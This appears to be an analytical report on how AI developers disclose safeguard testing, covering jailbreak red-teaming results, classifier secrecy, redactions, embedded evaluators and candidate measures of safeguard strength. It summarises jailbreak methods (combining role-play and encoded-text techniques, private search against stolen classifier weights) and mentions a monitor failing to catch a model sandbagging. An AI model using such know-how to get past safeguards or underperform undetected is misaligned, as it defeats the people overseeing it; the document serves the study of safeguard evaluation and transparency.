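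Google documents its hacking tests better than its other capability tests. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges and none of 13 newer ones that simulate a whole attack. It had 75 attempts at each challenge, and one success counted as solving it. Google DeepMind warns that the model had more attempts and better tools than its predecessors, so the scores are not strictly comparable. However, Google does not name the external testers, and it describes their findings on weapons without giving numbers.

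Google gives hardly any detail about safeguards that can be scored. It writes that its guardrails "may include" filters on queries, further training and processing of inputs, but doesn't specify which of them protect this model. It gets half a point for scope because it gives a useful rule that an answer is a violation if it provides concrete help with an attack, but not if it is generic or easy to find in a textbook. It gets the other half point for mentioning external red teams, though without names or findings.

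Astra's safeguards lose points for the omissions already described, such as the unstated pass marks and the hours that the four outside firms worked.

Safeguards score lower than dangerous capabilities for all three models on only one item, the size of the test set. Neither topic ever gets a full point for the pass mark. Companies are also often vague about which capability result would have changed their minds, so part of what looks like secrecy about safeguards is a weakness of system cards in general.

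The table gives no totals for Anthropic because its 2025 evidence is spread over a system card, an overview and the redacted safeguards report, and scoring the overview alone would be unfair. In the overview, Anthropic mentions "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" and a significant cut in false positives, but gives no figure for either. It refers readers to the longer redacted report, which contains some of the missing numbers.

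Anthropic's summary of the hacking safeguards for Fable 5.1 mostly compares them with those of other models. They produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely than Opus 5's to block a request. Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. The card then has longer sections on internal and outside testing, so a reader can at least look for the same kinds of facts about these safeguards as about the model's capabilities. For the biological safeguards, a reader has to start with the documents for an earlier model.

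### Other people's assessments

Outside reviewers have mostly judged how companies report capabilities, and they disagree. The Future of Life Institute rated the Opus 4 card "high" for detail on biology and chemistry, and OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro "moderate". But Reed and colleagues, using STREAM, scored the best-documented test in the o3 report slightly higher than the best-documented one in the Opus 4 card.

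The institute gave Anthropic credit for the breadth of its testing, which included more than ten evaluations and comparisons with both people and other models. STREAM instead scores the reporting of each test separately, so a company that runs many tests but describes each one briefly can do well under the institute's method and badly under STREAM. STREAM's approach is more useful for deciding whether to believe a particular result.

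A later version, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), recorded the scope and methods of each company's tests and any classification under the company's safety framework. This is closer to the eight items, but the indicator covers only capability tests, so it cannot show whether safeguards get equal treatment.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, comes closer to answering that question. It proposes that an outside reader should be able to trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the mitigations, and then to the remaining risk. If a step is missing, even a candid, detailed document may leave the reader with little more than the company's judgement.

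That criticism also applies to the eight-item score, which gives every item one point even though some matter more than others. Astra scores six out of eight on safeguards, but it doesn't give a pass mark, which a reader would need to understand how the test results led to the decision to release.

Reviews of safety frameworks assess what companies require of themselves, which is separate from how much they report. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 update, welcomes the new Tracked levels and a stronger security standard. It finds the section on governance thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. The improvements would narrow the gap in reporting only if Google also published more about how it meets the requirements.

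### Changes since 2025

For OpenAI, the difference in detail between dangerous capabilities and safeguards went from half a point for ChatGPT agent to one point for Astra, a change too small to mean much. The Astra card includes the share of harmless biology requests that the whole system refused, which is more useful than precision on a set of unknown makeup. But its account of outside jailbreak testing is less specific, because it leaves out the testers' names and hours, which the 2025 card gave for FAR.AI. Readers have more reason to want those details for Astra because it is the more dangerous model.

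The gap between how much Anthropic writes about capabilities and how much it writes about safeguards has narrowed for hacking and widened for biology, at least in the documents it publishes with each model. The Opus 4 card has about seven pages on hacking ability, and the new classifiers of May 2025 did not cover hacking. By September 2026, Anthropic gave slightly more space to safeguards against hacking than to capability tests. For biology, Anthropic wrote 16 pages on capability in both years, but the 25-page safeguards report of 2025 has no counterpart in the Fable 5.1 card.

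This arrangement seems to have lasted into November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable's safeguards in biology and cybersecurity as strong. The section headings in Mowshowitz's review suggest the new card is organized like the previous one, with biological threats under the policy evaluations and a separate chapter on cybersecurity.

There is no sign that Google had improved by early 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) came out in February. In the passage on hacking quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google reports that the model is more capable than Gemini 3 Pro and has again reached the alert threshold but not the Critical level. On safeguards, Google adds only that it continues to deploy mitigations, much as it had promised in November. The card is older than Google's current models, so it doesn't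 show whether Google has since begun to publish results for its safeguards.

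## Security as a reason to withhold safeguard details

OpenAI withheld some details of its internal Safeguards Report on ChatGPT agent, calling them "not suitable for public disclosure". It gives information that could help attackers as an example. Security is the only reason it names, though it may have had others.

Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. The details would help attackers.
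2. That harm would outweigh what the public gains from being able to check the safeguards.
3. No less revealing form of disclosure would give the public most of the same benefit.

All three have to hold for the particular detail in question. An attacker could do a great deal with a classifier's weights, but almost nothing with the number of hours testers spent attacking the classifier.

### How much each detail helps an attacker

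The table lists information roughly from most to least useful to an attacker. The order is based on reasoning about attacks, not experiments, and is debatable for the middle rows.

| Detail | Use to an attacker | Use to someone checking the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights and the scores that trigger a block | Search for jailbreaks in private | Small, without a laboratory to test them in |
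| Known weak areas, not yet repaired | Choose where to try first | Large |
| Exact rules on what to block | Word a request so that it falls just outside them | Large |
| Detailed threat scenarios | Learn which steps experts consider hardest or most promising | Large |
| Overall recall and false positive rate | Guess how many attempts an attack will take | Large |
| Number of flaws found and fixed | Very little | Large, if the testing effort is also known |
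| Hours and people spent on testing | Almost none | Needed to interpret "none found" |

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the classifier's weights. If a fraction q of an attacker's attempts gets past the live system, the attacker needs 1/q attempts on average to succeed, and the company can see all of them. With a copy of the classifier, the attacker can search in private and send only the attempts that beat the copy. If a fraction t of those also beats the live system, the average number of visible attempts falls to 1/t. If q is 0.1 percent and t is 20 percent, that is a drop from 1,000 attempts to 5. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on noticing attackers while they are still trying, so publishing the weights would undo much of their defence.

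Whether to withhold rules is harder to decide because users can discover many of them by trial and error. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's apps, the user sees that a weaker model answered. But users who probe for rules this way risk losing their accounts, which they wouldn't risk by reading published rules.

Anthropic seems to have weighed this differently for different dangers, since it publishes a fairly exact line between allowed and blocked requests for hacking but not for biology. One good reason would be that a precise list of forbidden biology questions also shows a weapon maker what to find out. The list would be an information hazard (true information that could help someone cause harm if published) even if no classifier existed. A published rule against help with ransomware doesn't help attackers to a comparable degree.

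The security argument for withholding details is weakest for the bottom rows of the table. An attacker who learns whether four firms spent 400 or 4,000 hours on Astra still doesn't know which prompts would get past its safeguards.

### The same catastrophe on both sides

A defender of secrecy might answer that even a tiny benefit to attackers is too much when the possible loss is a pandemic. But secrecy can also contribute to a pandemic, by leaving a hole in the safeguards that outsiders would have noticed. Let a be the increase in the probability of a catastrophe because publication helps attackers. Let b be the decrease because outsiders find faults, or because the company takes more care when it expects them to look. With a loss of size L, publication reduces the expected harm if:

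b × L > a × L, or simply b > a

The case for publishing a safeguard detail depends on whether publication makes a catastrophe more or less likely on balance. The size of the loss doesn't affect the answer because it is the same on both sides of the comparison. Publishing classifier weights probably adds much more risk than it removes. Publishing the number of hours spent on testing adds almost no risk, so even a small reduction in risk is enough to justify it.

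Nobody can estimate a and b well, but outside scrutiny does find real faults, as SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra did. SecureBio had private access, though, so its testing is better evidence for outside scrutiny in general than for publication.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have a long-standing rule against depending on secret designs. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system. Only the key, a short piece of secret information that the users can change, should need protecting. A modern cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, so someone who knows the whole algorithm still has to find the right one. If the key leaks, the users can replace it without changing the design. Publishing the algorithm also lets thousands of experts check it for mistakes.

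A learned classifier has nothing that works quite like a cryptographic key, which makes it harder for AI companies to publish how their safeguards work and rely on something else for security. The classifier separates harmful from harmless text using a very large set of numbers fixed in training, called weights, and someone who has them can calculate which changes to a request will lower its score. The weights have to stay secret, as a key does, but they make a poor key. An attacker can learn a little about where the classifier's boundary lies from every answer or block, whereas the output of a good cipher reveals practically nothing about its key. A company can replace the weights only by training a new classifier, which may well miss some of the same harmful requests.

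Kerckhoffs's principle is a useful warning against relying on secrecy for facts that attackers will work out anyway, such as the number of stages in a filter or whether it reads the user's messages as well as the model's answers. It does not show that companies should publish everything about their classifiers.

The companies largely behave as if they agree. OpenAI has released gpt-oss-safeguard, the model it compares with Astra's safety reasoner, for anyone to download, while keeping its full list of threats private. Anthropic's 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers explains how to train them and reports that one version cut the success rate of a set of artificial jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration system and published the results. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total, and four got through all eight levels,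 one of them with a universal jailbreak. These figures are close to the measure of hours per jailbreak that the Astra card lacks.

Publishing results for a demonstration system is less risky for a company, because attackers cannot use them directly on a product. But Anthropic was also open about a product when it gave more details of how its cybersecurity safeguards work in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It called breaking them "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", and evidently did not think that describing them would make them easy to break.

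### What a score gives away

Even if describing how a safeguard works is dangerous, a company could publish how well it works. An attacker who reads that a safeguard has a recall of 90 percent learns that one in ten harmful requests gets through, but not which ones.

The counter-reply is that results are rarely a single number. Readers who want to check the safeguards will ask for separate figures for each area of danger, and attackers can use those figures to find the weakest one. Suppose a system catches 95 percent of harmful requests in nine areas and 50 percent in a tenth. An attacker who picks an area at random gets through 9.5 percent of the time, while one who has read the breakdown can pick the weak area and get through half the time.

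Publishing a breakdown of filter performance by area does help attackers, but less than it seems. An attacker who wants a particular pathogen can't switch to the area with the weakest filter. One with no preference could probably find that area in a few dozen attempts, so the breakdown saves them an afternoon and some risk of a ban.

Publishing only the overall figure has a drawback too, because it hides the weak area from readers. In this example, overall recall is 90.5 percent if the areas are equally common, which looks reassuring. It would be better to publish the overall figure now and the breakdown once the company has repaired the weak area.

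OpenAI has sometimes published a weakness without waiting, such as its production monitor's failure to catch Astra sandbagging. Outsiders can't do much with this, since the failure helps the model avoid detection but doesn't help them get a forbidden answer. OpenAI published it even though later models may well have the card in their training data.

### What companies withhold about capabilities

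Companies withhold details of both safeguards and dangerous capabilities for security reasons. For capabilities, they usually withhold the method but publish the result.

OpenAI's account of SecureBio's test of whether Astra can get dangerous DNA past commercial screening is a good example of reporting an alarming result without giving would-be attackers instructions. OpenAI reports that the helpful-only version scored 0.728, slightly above Sol's 0.726, and that one answer was the first SecureBio had seen to earn full credit both for its strategy and for evading the screen. It also says that SecureBio's experts doubted how efficient and reliable the approach would be, but it does not describe the strategy.

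OpenAI treated unpatched software flaws in much the same way, publishing the number of zero-days Astra had found in one test while OpenAI was still reporting them to the maintainers. But it did not publish the number of new jailbreaks it had found in Astra's safeguards. If it is safe to publish the number of unrepaired flaws in other people's software, it is hard to see why it would be unsafe to publish the number of jailbreaks that OpenAI has already responded to.

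A software patch usually closes a particular hole for good, but a classifier trained to block one jailbreak may miss a similar one, so a description of an old jailbreak can stay useful to attackers for longer. That is a reason to withhold the jailbreak's wording, but not the number of jailbreaks found. OpenAI's practice in 2025 also counts against withholding such figures, since its ChatGPT agent card gave both the hours FAR.AI spent testing and the number of universal attacks the UK AI Security Institute found.

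Anthropic made its biggest disclosure about a gap in its safeguards after the gap was closed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic revealed in August 2026 that its biological classifiers had not been running on contractor traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Disclosing this while the gap was open would have told malicious contractors that the classifiers would not block them. Waiting until August removed most of that security risk, and the disclosure was still very useful to anyone judging how carefully Anthropic applies its safeguards.

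### Redacted reports

Readers of a redacted report can see that something is missing and, ideally, why. In its 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic said it redacted text that might "directly increase risks related to misuse" or reveal commercially sensitive information without a matching public benefit. Anthropic showed the redacted text to METR and to an internal team assigned to challenge the report, and asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

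Anthropic used nearly the same wording in a 2026 risk report but dropped the word "directly", so any information that would increase the risk of misuse now qualifies for redaction. It also promised the redacted text to "some external reviewers", whereas METR had seen all of it in 2025. These changes may be matters of drafting. In both versions, however, Anthropic weighs public benefit only when the reason for redaction is commercial. Under this wording, Anthropic should redact a passage that helps attackers slightly even if it helps the public enormously, which leaves out the second premise of the security argument.

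A reviewer who has seen the withheld text can partly make up for its absence. In March 2026, METR (2026) assessed the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 against four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. METR also saw five passages left out of the public version of the February 2026 Risk Report and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Otherwise, outsiders have little information about what was withheld. For example, one entry on the February report's contents page reads only "[Appendix redacted]".

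Confidential access has not stopped METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. After reviewing that report's section on automated research, METR (2026) said the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and loose questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

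Redaction marks don't reveal what a company rewrote or never included. The public August report said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. A reader of the public version would have been more confident than Anthropic was that the speedup was below two. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praises the company for volunteering so much alarming information, presuming that it is not "silently omitting the worst of it". Readers can't check this without access to the underlying records.

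### Evaluators inside the company

This is the main case for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company for weeks or months and see much of what its staff see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for instance on whether its monitors cover every use. An outsider could have tested the public version of Claude for a year without learning that the contractor traffic had no biological classifiers.

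In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic says that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would be useful to malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it is giving third-party evaluators deep access and having them share evidence and conclusions. A team from METR got access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

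The terms differ, and they clearly improve on earlier ones. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the newer terms. For Apollo Research, the terms appear in the announcement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

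| Evaluator | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can disclose anyway |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether important findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, on request, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; anything learned from staff that OpenAI will not confirm and Apollo cannot establish independently | How the redactions affect its conclusions, and any refusal by OpenAI to confirm a statement |
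| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request; all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI declined |

Transluce will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's management cannot hide them from everyone.

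The first large test of these terms had a mixed result. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers know about the redactions only because METR had the right to disclose them, and it also published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". It had justified the arrangement partly by the danger from attackers looking for a jailbreak, but it withheld this evidence mainly to avoid helping rival laboratories.

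Confidential review also requires the public to trust the reviewer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to serve as a check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are decent evidence that it can be critical, but they don't answer the point about authority.

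At OpenAI, the more immediate problem is access. Sam Altman, its chief executive, pledged in September to give evaluators employee-level access, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers say the programme falls far short of the promise. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had said by 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion.

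These assessments are also limited in subject. OpenAI says the first ones focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, and METR's October assessment at Anthropic was about automated research. But the details that OpenAI called unsuitable for disclosure in 2025 concerned people seeking help with biological weapons. OpenAI could handle those details as McCaslin and colleagues suggested for dangerous details of capability tests. It would give an independent evaluator the jailbreaks it found, the hours it took to find them and the internal pass marks, and let the evaluator state publicly whether they support the decision to release.

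## The lack of accepted measures of safeguard strength

Pass marks and testing hours are of little use to an attacker, so security is a weak reason for leaving them out. Companies may also leave them out because nobody has agreed on how to measure a safeguard, so there is no standard number to publish. Anthropic made a similar argument in its 2025 report on the ASL-3 safeguards, writing that a precise target for robustness was hard to set because no solid real-world statistics exist on how much AI helps people make weapons. It settled for a qualitative standard of identifying the most likely routes to harm and putting significant obstacles in the way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

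### Why a safeguard is harder to score

The strength of a safeguard depends on who is attacking it. Attackers change tactics when something blocks them, whereas a virology question stays the same after a model answers it correctly.

One success can prove that a model has a capability, as when Astra broke into a hardened browser. But a successful attack on a safeguard proves only that it has a weakness, and no finite number of failed attacks proves that it has none. Statistics can put an upper limit on the failure rate only if future attacks resemble those already tried, and a good attacker will look for a different kind of attack.

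Safeguards also change after release. Users find jailbreaks and share them, and companies retrain their classifiers. When OpenAI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol, its best automated jailbreak at first succeeded on 10 percent of the tasks in CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, and on none after OpenAI's fixes. Either number would be misleading if applied to the wrong time. Anthropic's 2025 report accounted for such changes by forecasting how often a weakness would exist. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

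Some misuse involves no jailbreak. OpenAI considers the possibility that a user will build an attack from individually allowed steps spread over several accounts and products. A test that scores one conversation at a time would miss such an attack.

Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a result depends on the tester. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison by FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,500 attacks on the model and found no universal jailbreak in any of five areas, including hacking. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its testing, often within hours. Before FAR.AI ran its test, OpenAI fixed the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, which may explain part of the difference, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The institute also had far better access, including the exact wording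 of OpenAI's policies and the safety reasoner's own reasoning, while FAR.AI sent fixed prompts through the public interface.

### Recall without false alarms

Even a well-measured number can leave out half of what a reader needs. Suppose a monitor reads 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. It has a recall of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 0.5 percent:

harmful conversations caught = 0.95 × 100 = 95

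harmless conversations flagged = 0.005 × 9,999,900 ≈ 50,000

The monitor raises more than 500 false alarms for every harmful conversation it catches. If a person spends five minutes on each flag, reviewing them takes about 4,200 hours, or more than two people's full-time work for a year. If the system instead blocks flagged conversations automatically, users will have harmless conversations blocked. A false positive rate of 0.01 percent would produce only about 1,000 false alarms, and a rate of 5 percent would produce 500,000. Recall is 95 percent in all three cases, so readers can learn little from recall alone about how the monitor would work in practice.

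A company can also raise recall just by making its classifier stricter, since a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the mostly harmless requests that its classifier blocks to be surer of catching the dangerous ones. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that its monitoring system had a recall of 94.8 percent for biology and 80.6 percent for cybersecurity on difficult cases, but it doesn't give the corresponding false positive rates. SecureBio found that Sol refused 1 percent of harmless biology requests, but this can't serve as the missing rate for biology because it comes from a different set of prompts and also counts the model's own refusals. Anthropic's 2025 report is a better example because it gives figures for both successful attacks and blocked harmless questions.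 Retraining a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 to 0.53 percent, but it also raised the share of harmless questions blocked on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

### Six candidate measures

Companies and outside testers already use several measures of how well a safeguard withstands attack. None of them is a standard across the industry.

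| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert time or cost to find a universal jailbreak | How much work an attacker has to do | Leaves out people who gave up; a shared jailbreak costs the next attacker nothing | Anthropic, for a demonstration system; FAR.AI, for seven models |
| Success rate by number of attempts | How much persistence helps | Usually ignores the risk of a ban | OpenAI, for refusals and prompt injection |
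| Attackers held out of training | Whether the defence works on unfamiliar attacks | The company still chooses the attackers | OpenAI, for refusals |
| Bug bounties | What outsiders can find for a given reward | Few reports may mean that few people looked | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Severity scales | How much harm a jailbreak makes possible | A number can hide several judgements | A draft from Anthropic; a common scale in preparation |
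| Ability lost under a jailbreak | How useful the model is once someone has broken its safeguards | Testers may stop at a passing answer | Anthropic and OpenAI |

Expert time is the easiest measure to understand, but one experiment can produce very different figures. In Anthropic's public challenge, the four people who got the model to answer all eight forbidden questions took at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. Anthropic presumably relied on that average when it assumed 50 hours in setting its top bounty. But all the participants together spent 3,700 hours, or 925 for each of those four people. Only one of the four used a universal jailbreak, so finding one arguably took all 3,700 hours. The 50-hour figure is more useful for thinking about a talented attacker, and the larger figures for thinking about a crowd of ordinary ones.

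FAR.AI measures safeguard strength by the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Its testers assembled attacks from 67 known techniques, such as role-play and encoded text, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one area. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a cost of about $58 and $278 per universal jailbreak. When an experienced tester chose the combinations, 385 out of 500 worked on Grok and 231 out of 500 on Gemini, so the dollar figures overstate what a skilled attacker would spend. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can give only a lower bound on the cost for those models.

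Plotting attackers' success rate against the number of attempts shows how well a model resists repeated attacks. OpenAI's test of Astra against held-out, adaptive attackers produced such a curve. A model that resists one attempt but fails after twenty would look strong if only a single refusal rate were reported, but the curve would show the weakness. However, the curve covers only the model and leaves out account bans, which might stop an attacker who needs many attempts.

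Bug bounties turn the question of safeguard strength into one about the price of a jailbreak. Anthropic planned to watch black markets for signs that universal jailbreaks were worth more than it paid, and to count how many people were actively looking for them. Both checks are sensible, since an expert who can sell a jailbreak for more than the bounty has little reason to report it. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Gleave adds that labs listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity and decide for themselves when to fix the problems.

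How much ability a model loses when jailbroken matters because a jailbreak can get the model to answer but make the answer worse. In Anthropic's challenge, successful answers contained on average about 70 percent as many of the expected details as a helpful-only model's answers. Anthropic found this somewhat reassuring, although it acknowledged that participants moved on to the next question as soon as they had a passing score. The 2026 results are less reassuring. With blocking turned off, Sol solved 83.0 percent of CyberGym tasks under OpenAI's best jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it. The UK institute's jailbreaks also appeared to preserve the model's hacking ability. Anthropic's figures may still hold for chemical weapons and the older model it tested, but a company can no longer assume that a jailbreak makes a model much weaker.

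### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. The rating adds up scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
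- How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker get hold of it?

Staff may raise the resulting level if they think it understates the danger, but may not lower it. If the answer to the first question is "not at all", the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other answers.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have rated highly. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This is reasonable as a measure of added risk, but it means a jailbreak's rating can fall because other companies' models have improved, even if no one has strengthened the safeguard.

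*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, says the scale is explicitly modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank software flaws. It lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners drafting the scale. On 1 September, OpenAI said it was working with industry partners to define a common jailbreak rating system. OpenAI did not name its partners, so this could be the same project or a rival one.

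Readers cannot yet apply such a scale to either company's cards. OpenAI published no severity levels or cut-off for Astra. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic stated that it had found no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak. If "critical" means CJS-4, that statement could be true however many jailbreaks Anthropic had found at CJS-3, which is still "high".

### From test results to an estimate of risk

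A severity scale describes a single jailbreak, but a company deciding on a release needs to know how all its safeguards together affect the risk. In *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute proposes a five-step process for working this out. The developer specifies whom the safeguards must stop and from doing what, describes the safeguards, gathers and assesses evidence, and then makes the argument that the safeguards are enough. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the institute identifies what was still missing, namely which metrics to use and what threshold on those metrics corresponds to a given level of risk.

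*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written with the institute, describes one way to measure safeguard strength. A hypothetical developer pays a red team to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. The developer tells testers when their accounts would have been banned rather than banning them, since real bans would make the results erratic. It then adds the time it would take to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

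The next step is to work out how much this delay matters. Let Q be the number of harmful requests an attacker would complete per day without safeguards, and E(r) the days spent evading safeguards to get r answers. If p is the chance that the attacker has succeeded by a given day, then:

p with safeguards, after r/Q + E(r) days = p without safeguards, after r/Q days

The attacker gets just as far, only later. Suppose a project takes 60 answers and an attacker could use three a day. Without safeguards it takes 20 days, and if evasion adds 40 days, it takes 60. The yearly harm is then:

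R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. If half of all attackers would persist for 20 days but only a tenth for 60, these safeguards cut the number who finish by 80 percent. The company can compare the added risk with a threshold it set beforehand.

This is the clearest available way to justify calling safeguards "sufficient" from a test result. It also works after release, when the developer keeps testing and has a month to respond if the estimated risk approaches the threshold. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards, and risk took three months to cross the threshold. That result depends on attackers needing a long time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the method is much harder to apply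 to an attack that takes a few requests, and they call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Experts have to estimate how many would-be bioterrorists there are and how patient they are, which brings back the problem that Anthropic raised.

Developers have only partly adopted this approach. Anthropic's 2025 report follows roughly the same steps, from a threat model to a conclusion about whether the safeguards are sufficient, but does not estimate the risk. Google DeepMind requires a safety case at its Critical levels. OpenAI's plot of Astra's resistance resembles the red team's curves, except that it counts attempts instead of days and leaves out the classifiers.

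### Measures that companies already have

If companies omit information about safeguards because accepted measures are lacking, they should omit only what they cannot measure. This explains some omissions, such as the remaining risk, for which no company publishes a figure. That is understandable, because nobody has a reliable way to turn a recall of 95 percent into a number of lives at risk.

The lack of accepted measures doesn't explain other omissions, and the clearest example is the change between two OpenAI cards. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI published the success rate of its best automated jailbreak before and after the fixes, how much ability the model kept when jailbroken, and that four outside firms had tested for more than a month from 3 June. In the Astra card a couple of months later, it reported new jailbreaks without a success rate and testing by four firms without a duration.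 It gave a comparable result only for old attacks, although it had recently published results using a measure for new ones. The Astra card's section on red-teaming also leaves out the UK institute's results. The institute may not have tested Astra's safeguards, or OpenAI may have chosen not to include the results.

Companies also have internal targets, such as the pass marks that OpenAI's framework calls for and the false positive rate that Anthropic aimed for in 2025. Anthropic's report describes that rate only as lower than the demonstration system's.

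This explanation fits Google DeepMind least well. Its report on Gemini 3 Pro contained no safeguard test results, though Anthropic had published block rates and hours of attack six months earlier. Google could have published a result along with any doubts about the measures. FAR.AI got a figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro using only the public interface.

A shared test has not led to the publication of named results, either. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a benchmark that scores each system twice, once on ordinary requests and once under a standard set of jailbreaks. The difference between the scores measures how much safety the attacks remove. But MLCommons removed the systems' names from the *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, so readers can learn that none received the top safety grade but can't tell which ones did worst.

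OpenAI published thresholds for three new biology capability tests in the Astra card even though it found them difficult to set. This is another reason to doubt that uncertainty about measurement prevents developers from publishing. OpenAI could also set and publish a threshold for a monitor's recall.

### The risk of false comparison

Companies could reply that numbers without a common standard do more harm than good, because people will compare them anyway. If one developer reports a recall of 80 percent on cases its investigators chose for being difficult, and another reports 99 percent on easy ones, the first will look worse because its test was harder. It may then make its next test easier.

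Measures of testing effort can be hard to compare even within one company. OpenAI reported more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated red-teaming for Sol and 200,000 for Astra, the more dangerous model. A reader can infer almost nothing from these totals about which model OpenAI tested more thoroughly, because the Astra figure is only a partial count and OpenAI says its newer attackers find more with the same amount of computing.

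Researchers don't agree on what counts as a successful jailbreak. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automated graders on answers that people had labelled. The graders use different definitions of success, and some agreed with the human labels much less than others, particularly on ambiguous answers where the model had not refused. In a check against human labels, FAR.AI's grader wrongly counted only 2.3 percent of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6 percent of real jailbreaks overall and 33 percent in biology. A different grader could have produced noticeably different results from the same conversations.

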